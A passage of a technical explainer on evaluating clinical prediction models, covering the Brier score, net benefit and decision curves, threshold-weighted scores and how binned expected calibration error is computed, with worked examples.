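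The two sets of predictions would look quite different on a calibration plot. The first overestimates risk everywhere, by an average of 0.095 rather than 0.1 because predictions cannot exceed 1. Subtracting 0.1 from each prediction would remove nearly all of this error. The second set is well calibrated over most of the scale. For example, half of the patients given 40% have a true probability of 30% and half have one of 50%, so 40% of them have the event. The second set's extra error comes from separating patients less well, which recalibration cannot fix. In the decomposition, the first set has worse reliability and the second has mostly worse resolution, but their total Brier scores are the same.

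The match is not exact in every population. For osteoporosis, the median was 0.064 with the constant bias and 0.061 with the random errors, because many true probabilities were below 0.1 and Hoessly set negative predictions to 0.

### Scores close to the prevalence baseline, or above it

A Brier score near π(1 − π) suggests that a model has learned nothing, but it may also mean that the outcome is hard to predict from the available information. Hoessly's perfect smoking model beat this baseline by a median of only 0.026, and the perfect osteoporosis model by 0.011.

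A Brier score only 0.011 lower than the score from predicting the average risk for everyone can still matter to patients. If a model predicts each patient's true probability, the expected difference between the two scores equals the variance of those probabilities. A variance of 0.011 is a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With an average risk of 7%, that is a large difference between patients, and a doctor could well use it to decide whom to send for a bone scan.

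Even a perfect model can score worse than the baseline by chance. With 300 patients and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 20%, perfect predictions did so in 6.0% of runs, compared with 3.0% for probabilities between 30% and 70%, and 1.9% for osteoporosis. This happens partly because the baseline uses the prevalence in the test set, which isn't known until the outcomes are known.

### Jewson's objection

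Even when two models are scored on the same patients and chance plays no part, the one with the lower Brier score can seem to be the worse model. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives an example, repeated by Hoessly, in which an event has a true probability of 10% and a prediction of 0 scores better than one of 25%. Jewson calls the prediction of 0 "a disaster" and regards 25% as merely inexact. Likewise, if the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a prediction of 0 scores better than one of 1 in 400.

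Jewson admits that this is an appeal to intuition and that nobody could prove the score wrong mathematically. He thinks people judge probabilities by ratios, whereas the Brier score uses differences. He would replace it with the likelihood, which gives the same ranking as log loss when models are tested on the same patients. In this example, log loss gives a better score to a prediction of 25%, which is two and a half times too high, than even to one of 2%, which is five times too low.

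Whether the intuition is right depends on the risk at which doctors treat. If they treat at 5%, the prediction of 0 denies treatment to patients who should have it, and the prediction of 25% leads to the right advice. If they treat at 20%, the prediction of 25% is the harmful one, because it leads them to treat patients whose true risk is only 10%. People who find the result absurd are probably picturing the lower threshold, which is reasonable in medicine, where missing a disease often does more harm than an unnecessary test. But the Brier formula doesn't account for the harm each kind of error does. The example therefore seems to be more a reason not to choose a model for a particular decision by Brier score alone than a fault in the score.

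### How much the score varies by chance

The same model would get a different score on another sample of similar patients. The table gives Hoessly's medians and the ranges that contained 95% of the runs.

| Model | Median | Range, 300 patients | Range, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, perfect | 0.168 | 0.145–0.191 | 0.156–0.181 |
| Smoking, 0.1 too high | 0.178 | 0.161–0.196 | 0.169–0.188 |
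| Osteoporosis, perfect | 0.054 | 0.037–0.074 | 0.045–0.065 |
| Osteoporosis, 0.1 too high | 0.064 | 0.050–0.080 | 0.057–0.073 |

Even with 1,000 patients, the ranges for the perfect and the biased models overlap, and many studies are smaller. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter of the studies had 353 patients or fewer.

*Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) derives an exact expression for this variation. *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*, in the documentation for the forecast-checking software METplus, gives it in a form equivalent to the variance of the individual squared errors divided by the number of patients. For the 1,000 radiographs, the standard error is 0.0062, so the score of 0.0641 has a 95% interval of about 0.052 to 0.076.

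A constant prediction of 8.6% on the same radiographs scores 0.0786, with an interval of 0.064 to 0.093. This interval overlaps the model's, but the overlap does not settle whether the model is better, because an unusual number of hard cases in the sample would have raised both scores. The better method is to subtract one squared error from the other for each patient and put an interval on the average difference. That difference is 0.0145 in the model's favour, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.025, which excludes 0.

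*Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) gives a similar example for models of survival time. Under one set of assumptions, the interval computed directly on the difference in Brier risk ran from −0.041 to −0.006, which favours the new model. Combining separate intervals for the two models gave a range of −0.047 to 0.002, which includes zero and so doesn't show which model is better.

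Hoessly recommends bootstrap intervals, which need no formula. To get an interval for the difference between two models' Brier scores, the analyst draws patients at random with replacement to make a new sample of the same size, scores both models on it, and records the difference. After a couple of thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Akhtar and colleagues did this with 2,000 repeats to compare CheXficient's usual prompts with an average over five sets of prompts. On the Montgomery data, averaging lowered the Brier score by 0.017, with an interval of 0.012 to 0.024, although there were only 138 images. If some patients contribute several images, drawing images instead of patients will probably make the interval too narrow.

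### How far the scaled Brier score helps

The scaled score divides the Brier score by π(1 − π), which removes the most obvious effect of prevalence. It ranks Hoessly's first pair correctly, giving about 0.13 to the perfect smoking model and about 0.02 to the biased osteoporosis model. It also shows the weakness of CheXficient's result on VinDr-CXR.

Scaling the Brier score cannot remove the effect of case mix. In Hoessly's pair of models with a prevalence of 50%, both have the same baseline of 0.25, so scaling does not change their order. The flawed model still ranks higher, with a scaled score of 0.28 against 0.20 for the perfect one. Hoessly therefore advises against comparing scaled scores across datasets too.

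Pooling different groups of patients can also inflate the scaled score. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where nobody can forecast the weather beyond knowing each island's usual climate. Forecasts drawn at random from the right climate should have no skill, and they had none when each island was scored separately. When the islands were pooled, the same forecasts had a positive scaled score, which grew as the two climates became more different.

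Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of outpatients and inpatients, with prevalences of 10% and 50%. A model that simply predicts the prevalence in each patient's group has a Brier score of 0.17. The pooled prevalence is 30%, so the baseline is 0.21 and the scaled score is 0.19, slightly above the radiograph model's 0.18. Hamill and Juras suggest computing the baseline separately in each group, which gives a scaled score of 0. Whether that is fairer depends on how the model is used. A doctor on the ward already knows that her patient is an inpatient, so she learns nothing from this model.

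Bradley and colleagues also found that the scaled score is biased when computed on a sample, and that for infrequent events it takes a few hundred cases to establish that forecasts have any skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a scaled score whose baseline comes from the test set is, strictly speaking, proper only as the sample becomes very large.

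They also proved that no proper score that averages a penalty over patients can give all uninformative predictions the same value. At a prevalence of 10%, predicting 10% for everyone has a scaled score of 0 and predicting 50% for everyone has a scaled score of −1.78, though neither distinguishes between patients. A negative scaled score may therefore come from a model that ranks patients well but has poorly calibrated probabilities. For example, CheXficient had a scaled score of −0.45 on VinDr-CXR despite an AUROC of 0.878.

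### Comparing models on the same patients

If two models make predictions for the same patients, the prevalence, case mix and outcomes are identical for both. The model with the lower expected Brier score therefore has predictions closer to the true probabilities, measured by squared distance. Van Calster and colleagues also consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on one dataset, even though its value has no intuitive meaning.

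Such a comparison can expose a model that has fitted the quirks of its training data. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes an experiment by Hilden and Gerds with two decision trees, a "greedy" one prone to this and a "modest" one less prone to it. On a validation set, the modest tree had the better Brier score, but the greedy tree did better on the net reclassification improvement, which measures how often a new model moves patients' risks in the right direction.

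The result still applies only to patients like those in the test. On the TBX11K images, CheXficient and another model, MedSigLIP, had almost the same AUROC (0.795 and 0.800), but CheXficient had a much lower Brier score (0.099 against 0.171). On the Shenzhen images, MedSigLIP had the lower Brier score (0.157 against 0.197), even though CheXficient ranked the patients better. A hospital choosing between the two would have to score both on its own patients.

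## The Brier score and treatment decisions

A hospital that compares two models by their Brier scores on its own patients can pick the one that leads to worse care, because the Brier score does not reflect how much harm each kind of mistake causes. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, takes that harm into account.

### What a threshold implies about harm

As in the ovarian tumour example, a threshold implies a ratio between two harms. Doctors who give antibiotics when the probability of infection is at least 5% consider one untreated infection as bad as 19 unnecessary courses.

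In general, at a threshold t the harm of one unnecessary treatment is t/(1 − t) times the benefit of treating one patient who has the disease. Net benefit subtracts harms from benefits at this rate:

net benefit = (true positives/N) − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

Among patients at or above the threshold, those who have the disease are true positives and those who do not are false positives. A gain of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to treating one more patient with the disease per 100 patients, with no increase in unnecessary treatment. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and no strategy can have a net benefit above the prevalence.

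A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. The model is useful at the thresholds where its curve is above both lines.

### Two tests that the Brier score ranks the wrong way round

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) describe a surgeon checking whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. If the test is positive, the surgeon removes the nodes, which is a fairly safe procedure. If the test misses the spread, the cancer comes back. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients, and there are two tests. The specific test detects 50% of cases and is correctly negative in 95% of the other patients. For the sensitive test, these figures are 95% and 50%.

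The table gives the results for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

| Strategy | Cases treated | Unnecessary treatments | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 100 | 40 | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 190 | 400 | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
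| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The Brier scores here count each test result as a prediction of 0 or 1, so they equal the error rate. The specific test makes 140 mistakes and the sensitive test makes 410, but 100 of the specific test's mistakes are missed cancers, compared with 10 of the sensitive test's. The sensitive test finds 90 more cancers but leads to 360 more unnecessary operations, or four for each extra cancer found. A surgeon with a 5% threshold would accept up to 19, so the sensitive test is clearly better for her. At a 20% threshold she would accept up to four, so the two tests are equally good.

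The paper's formula for net benefit uses TPR and FPR, which normally stand for the share of diseased patients and the share of healthy patients who test positive. The published results are correct only if TPR and FPR instead mean true positives and false positives as shares of all patients. For the specific test at a 5% threshold, this gives 0.100 − 0.040/19 = 0.098. The usual rates would give 0.497, which is impossible because net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence of 20%.

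Scoring a yes-or-no test as if it had predicted 0 or 1 may seem unfair, so Assel and colleagues also replaced each result with the frequency of disease among patients who had that result. A positive result on the sensitive test then becomes a prediction of 32%, and a negative result becomes 2%. This improves the sensitive test's Brier score to 0.139, but the specific test's score is still better, at 0.117.

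A similar reversal occurs with models that give continuous predictions. The same paper starts with a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.75 and creates two altered versions, one with the log odds of every prediction raised by 1 and the other with them lowered by 1. A patient with a true probability of 20% then gets about 40% from the first and 8% from the second.

| Model | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
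|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.1386 | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.1708 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.1540 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |

The model that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, but a lower net benefit at all three thresholds. At the 5% threshold, the difference in net benefit is equivalent to one treated case per 100 patients. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.1579 at that threshold, which is higher than the underestimating model's and slightly lower than the overestimating model's.

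The same problem can also occur when disease is common and unnecessary treatment is very harmful. If 70% of patients have the disease, for example, the more specific of two tests can have the higher net benefit but the worse Brier score.

Researchers have used Brier scores to make clinical recommendations. One study that Assel and colleagues cite used them to choose models for setting the dose of drugs that stimulate the ovaries. Another compared definitions of Zika infection, and a definition that identified only 29% of infections, with 97% specificity, had a much better Brier score than one that identified 81%, with 58% specificity.

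### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score does have a meaning in terms of decisions, and it explains these reversals. Let c be the decision threshold, and count a cost of c for each unnecessary treatment and 1 − c for each missed case. The ratio of the two costs is the one the threshold implies. At 5%, for example, they are 0.05 and 0.95, or 1 to 19. The decision cost at threshold c is

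cost(c) = c × (false positives/N) + (1 − c) × (missed cases/N)

Now take one patient with a prediction of p and add up her cost over every threshold from 0 to 1. If she does not have the disease, doctors treat her unnecessarily whenever the threshold is at or below p. The total is the integral of c from 0 to p, which is p²/2. If she has the disease, they miss it whenever the threshold is above p. The total is then the integral of 1 − c from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2. In both cases, the result is half her squared error. Averaging over patients gives

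Brier score = 2 × ∫₀¹ cost(c) dc

The Brier score is therefore twice the average decision cost when every threshold between 0 and 1 gets equal weight. This result goes back to the 1960s. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses it to answer Assel's critique, but the paper's main theorem omits the factor of 2. The specific test shows that the factor is needed. Its results do not change with the threshold, so its decision cost is 0.04c + 0.10(1 − c). The average over all thresholds is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, which is half the test's Brier score of 0.14. The factor does not affect how models rank, but it matters when comparing published values.

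The decision costs of the two tests show where the Brier score's ranking comes from.

| Threshold | Cost, specific test | Cost, sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.097 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 50% | 0.070 | 0.205 |
| 80% | 0.052 | 0.322 |

The sensitive test is better at thresholds below 20% and worse at thresholds above it. Integrated over thresholds, its loss is 0.009 lower in the range below 20% and 0.144 higher in the range above, because the upper range is four times as wide and the differences there are larger. But the Brier score gives a threshold of 80% as much weight as the surgeon's own, even though a threshold of 80% would mean that one unnecessary node removal is as bad as four missed cancers.

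Decision cost and net benefit contain the same information at any one threshold, because

net benefit = prevalence − cost(c)/(1 − c)

In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) conclude that the two measures always choose the same model when the threshold is fixed. They plot twice the decision cost against the threshold, and the area under this "Brier curve" equals the Brier score. They also suggest adding a line to the decision curve to show the highest net benefit a model could reach through recalibration alone. For Assel's overestimating model, this line is the curve of the well-calibrated model, because both models rank patients identically. Recalibration would add 0.001 to net benefit at a threshold of 5% and 0.029 at 20%. The gain at 20% is equivalent to about three more treated cases per 100 patients.

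### Restricting the score to a range of thresholds

If the trouble comes from thresholds that no clinician would choose, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Flores and colleagues define a Brier score for thresholds between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, which takes little more work than the ordinary one:

1. Raise every prediction below a to a, and lower every prediction above b to b.
2. Compute the Brier score of these clipped predictions.
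3. Subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same clipping.
4. Divide by b − a.

For thresholds between 5% and 20%, a positive test result becomes 0.20 and a negative one 0.05. An unnecessary treatment then adds a penalty of 0.20² − 0.05² = 0.0375, and a missed case adds 0.95² − 0.80² = 0.2625. The penalty for a missed case is seven times as large, the ratio implied by a threshold of 12.5%, the middle of the range. Dividing the average penalty per patient by the width of the range, 0.15, gives a score of 0.185 for the specific test and 0.118 for the sensitive test. Flores and colleagues report 0.18 and 0.12 from simulated patients. The sensitive test now has the better (lower) score, in agreement with net benefit at thresholds of 5% and 10%.

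The choice of range still affects the result. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone has a much higher net benefit than the specific test. But averaged over 5% to 20%, treating everyone has a restricted score of 0.20, slightly worse than the specific test, because it does badly near 20%.

Flores and colleagues also reran Assel's miscalibrated models, but these results are hard to trust. They give the well-calibrated model a worse Brier score (0.17) than the underestimating model (0.15). The two models rank patients identically, so a strictly proper score like the Brier score should favor the well-calibrated one. The results can also be checked against Assel's published net benefits, which imply decision losses at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% of 0.040, 0.076 and 0.126 for the overestimating model and 0.049, 0.091 and 0.127 for the underestimating model. A score restricted to this range should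 therefore favor the overestimating model, as net benefit does.

A case study of breast cancer prevention applies the same approach to real patients. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but experts have proposed different risk thresholds for doing so, 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from an American screening consortium. For one model, they adapted XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to a 2% threshold during training. This model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three, but the best clipped score between 1.66% and 3%, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A team choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model best suited to the decision.

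Clipping leaves the restricted score proper but no longer strictly proper. With a range of 5% to 20%, predictions of 0.1% and 4% are scored the same. This does no harm if the predictions are used only to decide whether to treat, but it makes the score useless for checking a low probability that a doctor will tell a patient.

### Weighting some thresholds more than others

A range with sharp limits treats 5% as fully relevant and 4.9% as irrelevant. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, instead multiply the decision cost at each threshold by a weight w(c) and integrate:

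weighted Brier score = ∫₀¹ cost(c) w(c) dc

The weighted Brier score averages the loss from treatment decisions across thresholds, using weights that form a probability distribution. Equal weights give half the ordinary Brier score. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the decision loss there, which ranks models in the same order as net benefit. The score is strictly proper as long as practically every threshold gets some weight, however small.

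Weighting all thresholds equally can hide differences between models. Two of their simulated models are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUROC (0.831) and scaled Brier score (0.372). At a threshold of 30%, however, the first has a net benefit of 0.327 and the second 0.384, a difference of nearly six treated cases per 100 patients. The second model separates patients better at low risk and the first at high risk, so the differences cancel out in the AUROC and the scaled Brier score. When low thresholds get more weight, the second model has the better (lower) weighted score, 0.073 against 0.096.

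Zhu and colleagues also used data on 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 men under surveillance for prostate cancer. They assumed that missing a progressing cancer is about seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which implies a threshold of 12.5%. They trained one model on the real biopsy results and another on results with simulated errors, and gave the second an extra simulated predictor that improved its ranking. The second model had the higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.76) but overestimated risk. The number of cancers that occurred was 73% of the number it predicted.

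With equal weights, the first model scored 0.076 and the second 0.078, and the confidence interval for the difference included 0. With weights concentrated around 12.5%, they scored 0.088 and 0.096, and the first model was clearly better. It also had the higher net benefit at 12.5%. The first model was still better with a narrower distribution of weights around the same peak, so Zhu and colleagues think a rough choice of weights is usually enough. Flores and colleagues are less convinced, because a doctor can name the lowest and highest sensible thresholds more easily than the spread of a mathematical distribution.

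A simpler idea is to multiply the squared errors of patients with the disease by seven and leave the other errors unchanged. Zhu and colleagues reject an earlier weighted score of this kind because its weights do not correspond to the consequences of decisions. Such a score also rewards false probabilities, since the best prediction for a patient with a true probability of 12.5% would be 50%.

### What averaging assumes about patients

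Net benefit and decision cost always rank two tests the same way at a single threshold, but they can rank them differently when averaged over several. Suppose half the patients have a threshold of 5% and half have one of 33.3%, and each test performs equally well in both groups. On net benefit, the sensitive test is ahead by 0.071 in the first group and behind by 0.090 in the second, so the specific test is better on average. On decision cost, the sensitive test is ahead by 0.0675 in the first group and behind by 0.060 in the second, so it is better on average.

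The two averages rest on different assumptions about why the thresholds differ. Net benefit counts each treated case as 1 in both groups, so the thresholds can differ only because the harm of unnecessary treatment does. That harm is 1/19 in the first group and 1/2 in the second. Decision cost sets the harms of a missed case and an unnecessary treatment to add up to 1, so both differ between the groups. The harm of a missed case is 0.95 in the first group and 0.67 in the second, and the harm of unnecessary treatment is 0.05 and 0.33.

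Flores and colleagues defend the second assumption with a simple model. Untreated disease carries a loss of 1 for every patient, and treatment carries a loss of c whether or not the patient needs it. The loss from a missed case is therefore 1 − c greater than the loss from a treated one. The model fits cases such as prostate cancer screening, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects are. It fits less well if treatment works better in some patients than in others, or if untreated disease harms some patients more than others.

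Millard and colleagues examine several clinical examples and find that neither assumption holds in general. Younger men may have a lower threshold for a prostate biopsy because they have more years of life to gain and a lower risk of complications. So the harm of a missed cancer falls with age while the harm of an unnecessary biopsy rises. This is closer to the Brier score's assumption, but the two changes would have to be equal in size for the sum of the two harms to stay constant. Net benefit's assumption could be right for two osteoporosis drugs if the better drug's extra effectiveness exactly balanced its higher price.

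*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) points out that how much is at stake also matters. It gives the example of two equally large groups of patients with thresholds of 10% and 11%. The drug has little benefit and does little harm in the first group, but the patients in the second are frail, and the choice is a matter of life and death. Giving the two net benefits equal weight would be a mistake, because nearly all the potential benefit and harm is in the second group. A threshold gives only the ratio of benefit to harm, so the analyst has to estimate their size separately.

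Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose an alternative, the continuous net benefit, which weights each threshold by a quantity that is large only if the benefit and the harm are both large. Under the Brier score's assumptions, the benefit at threshold c is 1 − c and the harm is c, so this weight is c(1 − c). It peaks at 50%, even though the Brier score gives decision costs at all thresholds equal weight. They see this peak as a reason the Brier score fits poorly with medicine, where most thresholds are much lower.

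They tried their measure on four ways of choosing patients for heart disease prevention, using data from the Framingham Heart Study. With thresholds for statins spread around 12%, the full model had a benefit of 7.2 treated cases per 100 people, a policy based on four risk markers had 6.2, and a smaller model had 5.8. At a single threshold of 10%, the figures were 7.7, 6.7 and 6.5, so averaging over a range of thresholds did not change the order. They warn that the results might be less reassuring for models whose decision curves cross. All such averages assume that a model works equally well for patients with different thresholds, which may be untrue if, for example, older patients have higher thresholds and less accurate predictions.

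### One threshold, a range or all of them

The two sides disagree less than the title of Assel's paper suggests. Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions independently of any clinical use, and they have used it themselves to compare versions of a model early in development. They object to using it to decide whether a test or model should enter practice. They also admit that net benefit requires a subjective choice of thresholds, and that it gives no single answer if the models' ranking changes within the range of reasonable thresholds. Flores and colleagues accept that the ordinary Brier score includes many irrelevant thresholds, and they recommend net benefit when the threshold is known.

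Evaluating a model at a single threshold is appropriate when a guideline or protocol sets one threshold for everybody and the harms behind it are not in dispute. Net benefit at that threshold then directly measures how useful the model is for the decision. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no decisions, is a special case that assumes a threshold of 50%, which treats a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad. Few doctors would agree, so accuracy is hard to justify for medical decisions, but Flores and colleagues found that it was the most common measure at two of the three machine learning conferences they surveyed.

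However, readers can learn little about the rest of the probability scale from net benefit at one threshold. Zhu and colleagues pushed a calibrated model's predictions away from 30% in both directions, without moving any patient across that threshold. Net benefit at 30% stayed at 0.384, while the scaled Brier score fell from 0.372 to 0.289. A hospital that later moved its threshold to 40% could get a lower net benefit than it expected.

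A range of thresholds is better when experts disagree, as they do about tamoxifen, or when patients reasonably want different things. The first step should be to look at the decision curves. If one model has the highest net benefit throughout the range, there is no need to average. If the curves cross, readers can use a restricted or weighted score to choose between the models, but only if they accept its assumption about how much harm each kind of error does. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (Talluri and Shete, 2016) proposes a weighted average of net benefit for this situation, on the assumption that each treated case is worth the same.

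Averaging over all thresholds makes sense when nobody yet knows what decisions the model will support, such as when a developer is choosing between versions of it before its use is settled. The Brier score is only one way to do this. Log loss averages the same decision losses but weights each threshold c by 1/[c(1 − c)]. This weight is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%, so log loss is better suited to models for ruling out disease.

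### When the prevalence is uncertain too

All these comparisons assume that the test set has the same prevalence as the clinic that will use the model. If the prevalence differs, the better choice can change even at the same threshold. In Assel's example, where the prevalence is 20%, the sensitive test has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. If both tests kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the specific test would have the higher net benefit at that threshold for any prevalence below 5%.

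*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for a model that will be used where the prevalence is uncertain. The analyst specifies how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. The method then adjusts each prediction to every prevalence in that range. For example, when the prevalence changes from 20% to 5%, a prediction of 20% becomes 5%, and a prediction of 71% becomes about 34%.

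The score is the average net benefit over the range of prevalences, with the weight spread evenly over the log odds of the prevalence. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half the weight below 1 in 1,000, whereas an even spread over the prevalence itself would put only about 9% there. The authors derive a formula that computes the score from a clipped version of log loss in one pass through the data.

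This version of net benefit also gives credit for each healthy patient whom doctors correctly leave untreated. At a given prevalence, the credit adds the same amount to every model's net benefit, so the models' ranking does not change, but the values are not comparable with those on an ordinary decision curve. For the specific test at a 5% threshold, net benefit would be 0.140 instead of 0.098.

The adjustment assumes that the model's scores for patients with the disease have the same distribution everywhere, and likewise for patients without it. That is doubtful if one hospital sees mostly early disease and another mostly advanced disease. The method also requires knowing how harmful a false positive is relative to a false negative. Flores and colleagues can extend it to cases where this is uncertain, but the formulas become so complicated that they leave a usable version to future work.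 An analyst who is unsure about both can at least repeat the calculation at several thresholds and check whether the same model still performs best.

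## How binned expected calibration error is computed

The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so the score alone doesn't show how far predictions are from observed frequencies. Binned ECE is meant to measure only that distance. It estimates a quantity that is simpler to define than the estimate itself.

### The true calibration error

Suppose a hospital had unlimited data. For any prediction p, it could look up all the patients who received that prediction and find the frequency of the finding among them, c(p). The true calibration error is the distance between prediction and frequency, averaged over all patients:

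true calibration error = average of |c(p) − p|

Expected calibration error is 0 when the event occurs as often as predicted at every level of predicted risk, which is called moderate calibration. A value of 0.03 means that predictions differ from the event frequency by three percentage points on average.

"Expected calibration error" can mean either the quantity being estimated or its binned estimate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) uses the name for the quantity itself, which it traces to work by Foster and Vohra in 1997. Medical papers usually use the name for the binned estimate. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by having the first E in ECE stand for "estimated".

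Calibration error has to be estimated because most models give nearly every patient a different prediction, which is also why Murphy's decomposition needs bins. Hartline and colleagues imagine patients whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and a model that predicts each probability exactly. The true calibration error is 0, but every prediction is at least 1/3 away from that patient's outcome, so a calculation that treats each prediction as its own group gives about 0.48. Grouping patients with similar predictions avoids this problem.

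### The calculation, step by step

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, and put each patient in the bin that contains her prediction.
2. In each bin, compute the mean prediction and the observed frequency of the finding.
3. Take the absolute difference between them, called the gap.
4. Multiply the gap by the bin's share of all patients.
5. Add up the results.

With nₖ patients in bin k, a mean prediction of pₖ and an observed frequency of oₖ, the formula is

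binned ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |oₖ − pₖ|

The table shows this calculation for the 1,000 radiographs, with one bin for each of the four predicted values. "Expected cases" is the sum of the predictions in each bin.

| Prediction | Radiographs | Expected cases | Actual cases | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 | 14 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 24 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
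| 0.80 | 40 | 32 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 86 | | 0.024 |

If these observed frequencies were the true ones, 0.024 would also be the true calibration error.

### How errors cancel inside a bin

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the formula in a form that makes cancellation easier to see. The formula takes the absolute difference between the actual and expected number of cases in each bin, adds up these differences, and divides by N. Because it takes the absolute value only once per bin, errors in opposite directions cancel if they are in the same bin and add up if they are in different bins.

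| Bins | Expected minus actual cases in each bin | Binned ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One bin | +4 | 0.004 |
| Two bins, split at 0.5 | −4, +8 | 0.012 |
| One bin per predicted value | 0, −10, +6, +8 | 0.024 |

The model underpredicts by ten cases at a prediction of 0.10 and overpredicts by six at 0.40 and eight at 0.80. With a single bin, these errors partly cancel, leaving a difference of four cases, and binned ECE is the difference between the average prediction and the prevalence. Splitting the scale at 0.5 puts the eight surplus cases at 0.80 in a separate bin, but the six at 0.40 still cancel part of the shortfall at 0.10.

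Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can never make the calibration error look larger than it is. It can make it look far smaller. For any choice of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, by having the model overestimate half the time and underestimate half the time within each bin. (With limited data, chance differences also push the estimate upwards.)

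### Choices that change the result

Two analysts can correctly compute different ECEs from the same predictions if they use different numbers of bins or place the boundaries differently. Equal-width bins span equal ranges of probability, while equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of patients. The table starts from ten equal-width bins and changes one or two choices at a time.

| Method | Result for the radiographs |
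|---|---|
| Ten equal-width bins, absolute gaps, weighted by bin size | 0.024 |
| Five equal-mass bins | 0.014 |
| Squared gaps, with a square root at the end | 0.052 |
| Equal weight for each non-empty bin | 0.088 |
| Equal weight for all ten bins, with empty ones counted as 0 | 0.035 |
| Sum over both classes, finding and no finding | 0.048 |

Five equal-width bins would also give 0.024. The five equal-mass bins give less because the last one has to hold 200 patients, so it mixes 100 who have a prediction of 0.10 with everyone at 0.40 and 0.80. (This assumes that cases are spread evenly among patients with the same prediction.)

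Squaring the gaps gives large errors more influence. The 40 radiographs at 0.80 account for a third of the ordinary ECE but 59% of the total when the gaps are squared. Roelofs and colleagues use squared gaps in their experiments because they consider very poorly calibrated predictions the most harmful. With squared gaps, the ECE is 0.052, which is the square root of the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition.

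Some authors also drop the weights. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a "calibration error" that adds the unweighted gaps, but prefers the weighted version because it is more stable. Without weights, a bin of three patients counts as much as one of 700. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that an equally weighted measure varied more than ECE with the number of bins, because extra bins gave sparse parts of the scale more influence.

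Empty bins have no mean prediction and no observed frequency, so software needs a rule for them. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) sets both to zero. Any rule that avoids dividing by zero works for ordinary ECE, because an empty bin has a weight of 0. If all bins are weighted equally, however, the choice of rule can change the result from 0.088 to 0.035.

The result can also depend on which bin includes a value that falls on an edge. A prediction of exactly 0.10 belongs to the first of ten bins under the definition in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) and to the second under the one in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*. For the radiographs, changing the definition leaves ordinary ECE unchanged but raises the equally weighted average from 0.088 to 0.104.

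The last row of the table gives the sum of the ECEs for each class, following the formula in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026). With two classes and symmetrical bins, this sum is twice the usual ECE, much as Brier's original formula gives twice the usual Brier score.

Roelofs and colleagues also describe a version that compares each patient's prediction, rather than the bin's mean prediction, with the bin's observed frequency. Errors within a bin can't cancel in the same way, so the result is never lower than ordinary ECE. But this version also counts normal variation between patients as error. With two bins split at 0.5, it gives 0.066 for the radiographs, well above the 0.024 found with four bins.

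### What medical papers report

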